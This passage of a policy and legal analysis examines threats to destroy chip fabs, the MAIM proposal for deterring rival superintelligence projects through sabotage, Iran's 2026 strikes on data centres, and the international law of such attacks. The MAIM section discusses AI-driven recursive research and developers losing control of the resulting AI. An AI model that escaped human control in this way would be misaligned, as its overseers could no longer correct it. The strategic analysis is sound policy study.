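These cases can't show how often such threats work. There are few of them, and most are famous because someone destroyed something, which usually means that deterrence had failed. Success is much harder for historians to show than failure, because a threat that worked might leave no trace. If a German officer had dropped a proposal to seize the mines after hearing Hägglöf's remark about the power stations, there might be no record of why.

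Fabs would be much harder to repair than oilfields. Japan had its own drillers and Kuwait could hire firefighters from many countries, but only ASML makes EUV machines. A delay of the same length would also deprive China of more than it did Japan, because chipmaking processes become outdated quickly while oil stays useful. Still, outsiders overestimated the delay in both the Indies and Kuwait, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions about how long a plant will stay out of use.

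Destroying the fabs would also hurt third countries more than the loss of oilfields did in the earlier cases. In 1942 the United States produced most of the world's oil, so the Allies could do without the Indies, and in 1990 Saudi Arabia could pump more. No country has the spare capacity to replace TSMC's chips, so Taiwan's friends would have a reason to ask it to spare the fabs, which the Allies did not have with the oilfields.

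The countries that carried out the destruction also had less to lose than Taiwan would. The Dutch wrecked installations in a colony when Germany already occupied their homeland, Iraq burned another country's wells, and Britain fired on another country's ships. The French sank their own fleet, but only after losing the war it was built for. Sweden's position was the most like Taiwan's, because it would have had to wreck one of its own main industries at home, but it never had to decide whether to do so.

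## Threats to sabotage a rival's data centres

Most of those threats were meant to keep a resource from an invader. A state may also want to stop a rival from finishing a project of its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects for this reason. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI.

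"Superintelligence Strategy" warns about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. The paper predicts that if the United States or China tried to build such AI alone, the other would sabotage the project. Each side would know this and so be discouraged from trying. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

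### The argument for MAIM

The argument depends on four claims:

1. No great power could tolerate a rival's bid for decisive power through AI.
2. Other states would see the bid in time.
3. They could sabotage it.
4. The state they sabotaged would hold back from a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the only state with superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. They think the most likely route to such AI is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. The developers might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger their allies as much as their enemies.

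Under MAIM, unlike the Taiwan proposal, a state would attack a facility that its rival owns, to stop the work there, and could do so without an invasion having taken place. The attacker would give up nothing of its own and may gain a great deal, so the rival has little reason to doubt that it would want to attack. The rival may still doubt that the attacker would risk retaliation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe that gives the other side several chances to back down.

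| Step | What it could do | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Spoil a training run | Developers can return to an earlier saved copy |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupt or damage many machines | It may reach only some of them before the operators stop it |
| Physical attack | Destroy buildings, chips or power supplies | It could mean bombing a nuclear power |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten things unrelated to AI | It could turn into a general war |

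Several of these doubts come from *Refining MAIM* (2025), in which David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. He also points out that the last step changes the threat from deterrence by denial (sabotaging an AI project) to deterrence by punishment (attacking anything else).

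### Prediction or recommendation?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complain that the paper doesn't make clear whether it is predicting that states will behave like this or recommending that they should. A defender of the paper, replying under their essay, conceded that it could have been clearer. The defender reads it as predicting that states can and will cripple threatening projects, and as recommending that states keep each other's projects open to attack.

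Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly say that they are not calling for anyone to bomb data centres, since they want the threat to make attacks unnecessary. But MAIM is a policy recommendation as well as a description of a dynamic. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Hendrycks as wanting the ability to mount cyberattacks on data centres "as a deterrent", and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents MAIM as a strategy for the United States. A government that took this advice would have to prepare attacks and be willing to carry them out if the threat failed.

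### Would a rival's lead be intolerable?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In 2025, they put China about six months behind the United States and saw no sudden jumps in ability. China could also steal an American model, or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep its deterrent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If automated research ran ten times faster than the normal pace, a six-month lead would amount to five years of normal progress, and the follower might never catch up. The main disagreement is over whether research can speed up that much, which nobody can settle before someone tries.

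MAIM requires only that governments believe in the danger, even if it is not real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, but adds that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack.

A government could also fail to be afraid when it should. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reports that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might not react until it is too late. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.

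*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores a different way to reduce the danger, in which the United States would decide not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries even if its AI made that possible, and would try to convince them of this beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja think such assurances would fail, because Russia, for example, wouldn't trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney agrees that it is hard to make a promise that still binds a country once nobody can punish it. But reassuring a worried government even slightly might be enough to stop it from attacking.

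### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) addresses the second claim. Spies can count chips and watch data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American policymakers and many leading developers in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and equipment than American companies were using.

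He also thinks that progress could come too fast for spies to report it, and that both countries spread their work over many laboratories and sites. Spying could itself raise tensions, since an agent who can watch a rival's project can often steal from it. Rendall and colleagues write that a government can count missiles, but even developers' tests of an AI system's abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

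A government could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance in any year that a rival has begun a recursion. Spies would notice a real one 80% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. True alarms would come in 8% of years and false alarms in 9%, so only about 47% of alarms would be true.

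The government might attack even if the alarm is probably false. If it counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100, and expects an attack to succeed but bring a loss of 20, attacking has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance that the alarm is true is above 20%.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposal includes inspections and other transparency measures that should reduce mistakes. They are right that governments could panic even without MAIM. But a government that has already prepared sabotage can act on a false alarm sooner, so the preparations make mistakes more dangerous until the inspections are in place.

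Abecassis thinks the plan for getting inspections is circular, because a state is supposed to get them by threatening sabotage but can't tell when to carry out the threat until it has them. He thinks the only way out is to threaten other assets, which would look a lot like blackmail.

Arnold describes security at American laboratories as lax and Chinese companies as harder to infiltrate, although many of them publish their models. China might therefore detect an American project early while the United States missed a Chinese one, and the deterrence would not be mutual.

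### Where to draw the line

Launching a nuclear missile crosses an obvious line. Wildeford and Delaney see no such line in AI development, where a country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Strategists call this salami slicing.

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. Abecassis accepts that this is a real danger sign but thinks it comes too late. Companies will gradually hand over more of their research to AI, so there may be no particular day when it becomes fully automated. A model that is good at ordinary programming will also be good at much of AI research, so there is little difference between permitted and forbidden work.

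The two sides also disagree about how fast a recursion would happen. Abecassis thinks it could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that if the warning did come too late, states could agree on an earlier line.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never defined "sufficiently destructive", and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

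These examples show that a vague line can work when everybody can see what happened. A blackout or an aircraft over the border is public within minutes, but a recursion would begin gradually inside a company's buildings. The two governments might then disagree about what had happened as well as where the line was.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a line that inspectors might find easier to check, such as training a model that reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. These activities would be much easier to see, but a line there would also stop a great deal of harmless AI, which MAIM's proponents want to keep.

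### Could sabotage stop it?

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI developers train the most advanced models on billions of dollars' worth of equipment. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and the chips come through supply chains that a powerful state could interrupt for months or years.

Wildeford and Delaney reply that developers can rebuild a data centre, move the work to another one or spread a training run across many sites. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted development. He admits this is a small sample, and the results depend on what the organisers assume about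 sabotage.

A delay might not deter anyone if the prize is large enough. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or goes ahead and suffers sabotage, so the threat does little to discourage it from trying.

Suppose that a project costs 10 and would bring 100 if it succeeded, and that sabotage stops it with probability *s*. Going ahead is worth

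100 × (1 − *s*) − 10,

which is positive unless *s* is above 0.9. If success would bring 1,000, *s* has to be above 0.99. A saboteur with only an even chance of stopping the project would need to threaten further losses of more than 40 in the first case and more than 490 in the second. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from denial towards punishment. The more a state stands to gain from superintelligence, the less an imperfect saboteur can achieve by attacking only the project.

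Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be worth having even if a rival continued its project despite the threat. The rival would have to spend money protecting the project, which would slow its research. It might also choose safer methods if states reserved their threats for the riskiest ones, and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing and observing a rival that the threat failed to deter.

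Delay may matter more than Abecassis allows, because a state fears the size of a rival's lead. If China were six months behind and its sabotage delayed American developers by eight months, China would be two months ahead. The United States would then have a reason to sabotage China, and the result might look like the tabletop games, with neither side far ahead and both moving slowly. Hendrycks and his co-authors might count that as success, provided neither side escalated further.

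### If only missiles are left

Developers can protect themselves against milder forms of sabotage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that AI might improve surveillance and cyber defence until covert sabotage no longer worked. MAIM would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Governments would have no limited way to express mild concern.

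MAIM implies that states should leave their AI projects somewhat exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protective measures that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists policies that a supporter of MAIM might adopt, including building data centres far from cities and military bases, and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that for these threats to work, security must be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. But many criminals use the same weaknesses as intelligence services, and companies have commercial reasons to fix them. Governments would have to persuade companies to leave their most valuable product open to a foreign power, which seems unlikely without a treaty that binds both sides.

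*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, openly provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort once diplomacy has failed. States would agree in advance on what they forbid and when they could use force. The treaty would be much more demanding than MAIM, because rivals would first have to agree to stop trying to build superintelligence.

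### Would the victim hold back?

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States warned of a nuclear response to cyberattacks. Wildeford and Delaney see this as a reason to doubt MAIM. If the warning works, it might also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war.

Abecassis and Delaney both think the escalation ladder could help somewhat, because a state that started with minor sabotage could show that it was serious while leaving time to negotiate. Delaney also thinks American voters care much more about avoiding a world war than about dominating other countries with AI. China might make it easier for Washington to back down by slowing its own projects too. But American politicians might see any concession as giving in to blackmail.

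*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why a race to human-level AI might be less stable than a nuclear standoff. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of mounting the strike. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*.

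With *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and *π* = 0.1, the prize would have to be worth more than 9,100 to justify a first strike. Each side can safely wait because the threat of retaliation makes striking first unattractive. In the model's AI race, the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser can't retaliate, so waiting is no longer safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. They call it preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it can work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. They made this comparison in September 2025. Five months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, so preemption did not keep the peace for long, whatever part the nuclear programme played in the decision.

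Delaney estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected to lose almost all its power, would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Combined with his 70% for China's fear, this gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The result would be 15% if each estimate were ten percentage points lower, and 39% if each were ten points higher. These estimates are one careful reader's guesses, and they only partly account for the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States expects sabotage and never starts the race.

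### The attacks of 2026

States began attacking data centres with drones and missiles in 2026, though not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Iran's war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February, according to Small Wars Journal. Iran hit Amazon's data centres the next day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iranian drones damage two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain | Amazon's own statement and several news reports |
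| The war's early days | Iran publishes a list of 29 technology targets | One major news report, without an exact date |
| 3 April | Iran threatens the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi | An Iranian video |
| 21 July | Iran attacks Amazon in Bahrain again | Iranian statements and a major news report |
| Before 4 August | The United States attacks an Iranian data centre | One major news report, without a date or place |

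Accounts differ on the date of the first Bahrain strike. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates it to 30 April, but AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), from early March, quotes Amazon saying a drone had landed near the Bahrain site and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* gives the date as Sunday 1 March, so the damage in Bahrain began in March. CNN may have left out the near miss and counted from a later direct hit, or it may have the wrong date.

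Amazon groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three zones, with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The March drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. The drones caused fires and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Tom's Hardware reports that several large banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem had problems because of the outage.

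Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which carried out the attacks, said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon runs computing for the American military there. Amazon declined to comment. An American contractor told reporters that classified government work stays in US facilities, but that some less sensitive data might have been in the region.

The Guards' list of 29 targets included sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Palantir. After the July attack, they said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guards claimed to have used cruise missiles. CNN says satellite images showed extensive damage, though the images don't confirm that Iran destroyed the site.

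CNN also reports the American attack, which it describes as a response to Iran's. By early August, the two countries had attacked at least five data centres, by CNN's count. Without a date for the American strike, this reporting can't show whether Iran changed its behaviour afterwards.

### Months of outage

Amazon's sites were still mostly offline more than six months after the first strikes. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that more than 130 computing services were disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and that Amazon had restored only five in each country. Some customers permanently lost data, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026).

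The strikes did little harm outside the Gulf. AP called the disruption localised and limited, unlike earlier software faults at Amazon that had affected users around the world. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and the UAE let some organisations send data abroad, which its rules usually forbid. The strikes support both sides of the argument about sabotage. A few drones put expensive buildings out of use for months, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect, but much of the work could continue elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney would expect.

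AI data centres may be more vulnerable than the ones Iran hit. The Wall Street Journal notes that they tend to be much bigger, which makes them easier targets, and that each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. At that price, the five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would cost at least $250 billion. A large training run would also be harder to move than a bank's records, because few sites have enough chips to take it over.

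### The threat against Stargate

That campus includes Stargate UAE, a project involving OpenAI and several other technology companies. On 3 April the Revolutionary Guards released a video that zoomed in on apparently empty desert and then showed what they said was the site. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that a spokesman, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, promised "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States struck Iranian power plants.

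This was a deterrent threat in the full sense, because it specified an action and what would follow. By contrast, CNN describes the list of 29 targets as sites that Iran planned to strike, and a company or government can't avoid an attack that will come whatever it does.

Reports from September describe Stargate as a site that Iran had threatened, and don't mention an attack on it. That doesn't show that the threat worked, which would require evidence that Washington spared power plants it would otherwise have bombed, and that the threat to Stargate was the reason. Zolfaghari had threatened power plants and energy facilities across the region in the same statement, and Washington might have cared more about those. Iran also had a reason not to attack Stargate yet, because it couldn't keep threatening the site after destroying it.

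The threat and the earlier strikes affected the project. The Wall Street Journal's sources said OpenAI had still not signed a lease. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people who said the war had made the UAE reconsider how and where to build. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus.

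Emirati officials have also discussed putting data centres underground and placing anti-drone defences beside them, according to The Wall Street Journal. These measures would add to an already enormous cost. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that owners can do little to protect data centres against bombs. Insurance has become much more expensive, and some insurers won't cover certain risks.

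Investors haven't abandoned the Gulf. Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft is still building one in Abu Dhabi. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security firm Infoblox, compared the data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz and said, "if you hit two, you scare the others off". His prediction has been only partly true so far. The companies seem to want more protection and a better price for the risk, and the Gulf states can afford both.

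### Did the threats deter anyone?

By April, Iran had shown that it was able and willing to hit a data centre, which made its threats more credible than most. But the war was still going on in September, so at most the threats restrained the United States from particular attacks, and the public record doesn't show which, if any.

Iran evidently still thinks the threat is useful. In October, its state broadcaster PressTV warned in *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) that further American attacks could put data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables across the region at risk. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports a more extravagant claim, that strikes on American AI infrastructure could cause a crisis worse than the one that began in 1929. The damage in 2026 was mostly local, which gives little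 support to that claim.

We can learn even less from the attacks about whether MAIM would deter. Iran said it was hitting a supplier to the American military, and nobody has suggested it was trying to stop an AI system from becoming too powerful. It didn't need to detect a secret project or decide when research had gone too far. It was also already at war, so it didn't have to weigh whether a strike would start one. A Chinese government considering sabotage in peacetime would have to weigh that risk, and its targets would be on American soil instead of in a third country within 200 miles of its launchers.

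Under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja want large AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and they count on the cost of hiding or protecting the projects to keep them that way. But after one round of attacks, the UAE decided to spread out and harden a project it had meant to build in one place. If the United States and China reacted to threats in the same way, each threat would make the next act of sabotage harder, and the gentler methods might stop working first.

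## What the law permits

A government that wrecks its own factory is in a very different legal position from one that fires a missile at another country's, even if both want to keep the same machines from the same enemy. Under international law, the UN Charter limits when a state may use force against another state, and the law of war limits what armies may do once they are fighting. The law of war binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Contracts and national laws largely determine who pays for the damage.

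### A government that destroys its own industry

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, restricts scorched-earth tactics. Article 54 forbids armies to destroy "objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population", such as crops and drinking-water installations, to deny people food or water. Paragraph 5 allows a country resisting an invasion to destroy even these objects on national territory it still controls, "where required by imperative military necessity".

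Article 54 protects things civilians need to survive, such as food and water, so it doesn't cover chip factories. The article could matter if Taiwan stopped a factory by cutting off water or power that nearby homes also use. Even then, the ban might not apply, because Taiwan's purpose would be to stop the factory rather than to deprive civilians of water.

The protocol also bans attacks on civilian property, but Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Taiwanese engineers disabling a Taiwanese fab would not be attacking an adversary. This changes once Chinese troops hold the building, because Article 49 extends the rules to national territory under enemy control. For a Taiwanese missile strike on a captured fab to be lawful, the fab would have to be contributing to China's military action, which is hard to argue if it can't produce a chip for months, and the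 harm to any engineers inside could not be excessive. Taiwan would therefore have much more legal freedom before losing a fab than after, which is another reason to decide early.

China joined the protocol in 1983, but Taiwan and the United States are not parties. States that haven't joined must still follow customary law, the rules that most states observe because they consider them binding. Those rules include the main ones on choosing targets. Beijing might call the war an internal one, since it regards Taiwan as part of China, and fewer treaty rules would then apply.

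Taiwan would still owe duties to the people in and around the fab. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) held that the right to life under the main UN treaty on civil rights still applies in wartime, although the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary. Taiwan made that treaty part of its domestic law in 2009. If the government demolished a fab without first evacuating the staff, its decision would be hard to defend in a Taiwanese court.

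The staff might also worry about becoming lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three conditions that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses to decide whether someone is doing so. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or protected people or property; it must cause that harm directly; and it must be designed to help one side against the other. An engineer who disabled a fab during an invasion would probably meet the third condition. The first two are doubtful, because the lost chips might not have reached a Chinese weapon for months, if ever. A Chinese commander might still conclude that the engineer met all three.

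Demolition could also release hazardous chemicals. Article 55 of the protocol protects the environment against damage that is "widespread, long-term and severe". Damage must meet all three conditions, and damage around one factory rarely would. The protocol's special protection for dangerous installations covers only dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, not fabs. But the International Court of Justice said that states must consider the environment when they judge whether an action is necessary and proportionate. This favours a remote shutdown over demolition if both would work equally well.

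### Who would compensate TSMC

Taiwan's constitution protects private property. It also lets the president issue emergency decrees with the cabinet's approval. The president must submit a decree to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if the legislature doesn't confirm it. A decree could probably authorise the army to take over a chip factory and disable it. Taiwan's constitutional court held in 1996 that the state owes reasonable compensation to an owner who makes a special sacrifice for the public good. That case concerned private land that had become a public road, and it isn't clear that the court would extend the principle to a factory the enemy was about to capture.

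In *United States v. Caltex, Inc* (1952), the US Supreme Court held that the constitution didn't entitle an owner to compensation for property that the army destroyed to prevent its imminent capture. The US Army had requisitioned oil companies' terminals in Manila's Pandacan district in December 1941, as Japanese forces approached the city, and demolished them four days later. According to vLex's *Caltex v. United States*, the government paid for the oil it had used or destroyed and for requisitioned rolling stock, but refused to pay for the terminals. The companies sued and won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 7–2, as Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause* records. The dissenters thought the public should bear a loss that the government had imposed for the public's benefit.

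*Caltex* doesn't bind Taiwan's courts, but it shows that even a country with strong property rights may not compensate the owner. The word "imminent" also matters, because a government that disabled a fab on the first day of an invasion, with Chinese troops still at sea, would have a weaker case for refusing to pay than one that waited until the troops were at the fab's gate.

Winning a compensation claim might not help TSMC much if Taiwan lost the war, because the government that owed the money might no longer control any funds. Taiwan could pass a compensation law in peacetime and hold money abroad to back it. That would also give TSMC's managers less reason to resist an order to disable the fabs.

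### An ally acting with or without consent

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any State". Foreign forces don't breach the article if they act on a country's territory with its consent. If Taiwan is a state, its government could therefore ask the United States to bomb a chip factory there.

The difficulty is whether Taiwan is a state. Julian Ku, a professor of constitutional law at Hofstra University, explains Beijing's position in a 2025 talk (*Talking Points*). Beijing argues that if Taiwan isn't a state, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter doesn't protect it from China, and that if it is part of China, American military action there violates China's territory. Ku cites a study that found about 142 countries, or 74% of UN members, had explicitly endorsed Beijing's One China Principle. He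 also sets out three alternatives to Beijing's position.

| View of Taiwan's status | China invades | The US disables a fab at Taipei's request | The US does so without Taipei's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of China | Lawful, in Beijing's view | Unlawful, unless Beijing agrees | Unlawful, unless Beijing agrees |
| A separate state | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| A de facto regime, which governs territory without recognition as a state | Unlawful, according to some scholars | Probably lawful | Unlawful on the same reasoning |
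| A people with a right to self-determination | Arguably unlawful | Little precedent | Hard to justify |

Ku discusses an invasion and the defence of Taiwan, and the last two columns apply his reasoning to chip factories. Any theory that protects Taiwan from a Chinese attack also protects it from an American one, and none of the four views gives the United States a right to destroy the factories against Taipei's wishes.

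Collective self-defence allows one country to help another repel an armed attack, but the International Court of Justice held in a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua that the victim has to ask for help. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Elbridge Colby's view that the decision shouldn't be left to Taiwan. The United States couldn't easily claim to be defending itself either, because the capture of a foreign supplier isn't an armed attack on its customers. Robert O'Brien's comparison with Britain's attack on the French fleet doesn't solve the problem, because the attack took place five years before the UN Charter existed.

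Taipei's consent could also become uncertain during the war. If its leaders were dead or cut off, a local commander might ask for a strike without the authority to do so. A written peacetime agreement naming who could give consent would reduce this risk. But it would be highly controversial, and Beijing would call it interference in China's affairs.

Ku thinks the arguments for defending Taiwan are "perfectly reasonable" but expects most countries to reject them, and he can imagine the UN General Assembly condemning the United States. He doesn't expect this to restrain Washington much. He says Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines take the Charter's limits more seriously, so an American attack on a fab without Taipei's consent could drive away the allies the United States needed for the rest of the war.

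An ally would also have to obey the law of war. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid armies to destroy the enemy's property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. TSMC's fabs wouldn't be enemy property while Taiwan held them, so this rule doesn't clearly apply to an American strike. But an ally that attacked a captured fab would probably have to meet a similar standard.

Courts have been forgiving about how commanders judge necessity. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for devastating northern Norway during a retreat in 1944. He had expected the Soviet army to follow, but it never did in strength. The tribunal acquitted him of that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, given what he knew. An American officer could likewise be badly mistaken about the need to disable a fab and still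 have a defence. With an automatic trigger, nobody judges necessity at the time, so the designers would have to defend a judgement they had made years earlier.

### A company that stops its customer's machines

If ASML shut down TSMC's machines, a lawyer would first examine the sales or service contract between the two companies, whose terms aren't public. If TSMC had agreed to the shutdown, it would have little to sue over. Otherwise, ASML would need a contract clause allowing the shutdown or a government order requiring it.

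Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from its obligations when events such as war make performance impossible. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, explain that a court will look closely at the wording. If the clause doesn't mention war, the company may have to show that nobody could have foreseen the disruption, which could be hard because people have been predicting an invasion of Taiwan for years. The lawyers advise companies to name war, sanctions and export controls in the clause.

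Force majeure could excuse ASML for failing to send parts or engineers. It wouldn't obviously excuse a command that stops a machine TSMC has bought, because that is a deliberate act rather than a failure to perform. Withdrawing service is therefore legally much safer for ASML than using the reported remote shutdown.

The Dutch government could help by giving an order, but its known powers fit the situation poorly. It can refuse export licences for machines, parts and technical help, but that again only stops ASML from providing something. In September 2025 it used a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to control major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. It suspended the order that November, after China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips. The act is meant to keep goods available, so it would be an odd basis for disabling machines in Taiwan. Parliament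 could pass a clearer law, but everyone would then know that the shutdown was real.

An order would also make the shutdown an act of the Dutch state under international law. Taipei's consent would then matter as it would for an American air strike, although temporarily stopping a machine is much less likely to count as force than blowing it up.

Customers such as Apple or Nvidia could sue TSMC for chips it failed to deliver, and TSMC would plead force majeure. That defence works best when the cause was outside the company's control, so it would be weak if TSMC's managers had disabled the fabs on their own initiative. The managers would have good reason to insist on a written government order first. Suing ASML would be harder because the customers have no contract with it over TSMC's chips.

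Foreign investors own most of TSMC's shares, but shareholders usually can't claim for harm done to the company itself. In a 1970 case about a Canadian company operating in Spain, the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium claim on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. Investment treaties sometimes get around this. Hickey and colleagues explain that these treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host country before an international tribunal, for instance for failing to protect the investment from harm. But many treaties exempt measures that a government takes for its essential security, and destroying a factory to stop an invader could well qualify. Taiwan also isn't a party to the main convention on investment arbitration, so an investor would need a separate agreement between Taiwan and the investor's home country.

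These treaties allow claims only against the host country, so they wouldn't help if the United States destroyed the fabs. An owner could sue in the American courts instead, but *Caltex* would be one obstacle. Another would be a federal appeals court's 2004 ruling on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998. The owner sought compensation, but the court ruled that it couldn't review the president's decision to treat the factory as an enemy target. TSMC isn't an enemy, so its lawyers could argue that its case is different, but they might not win.

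### When a data centre is a lawful target

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I limits attacks to military objectives, which are objects that both "make an effective contribution to military action" and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers "a definite military advantage" at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States haven't joined the protocol, but they accept this definition or have to follow it as customary law, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

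A data centre can meet the test through its current use, such as running an army's targeting software, or through a planned future use. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough, because the particular building has to serve the military. Just Security also argues that having trained an AI model before the war doesn't make a centre a target if the centre has no further military role.

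When in doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards attacked Amazon's centres in March "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. If that was the purpose, the attack was unlawful, because an army has to identify a military objective before it attacks. Iran's other explanation, that the centres already supported American military and intelligence work, would be a valid reason if true.

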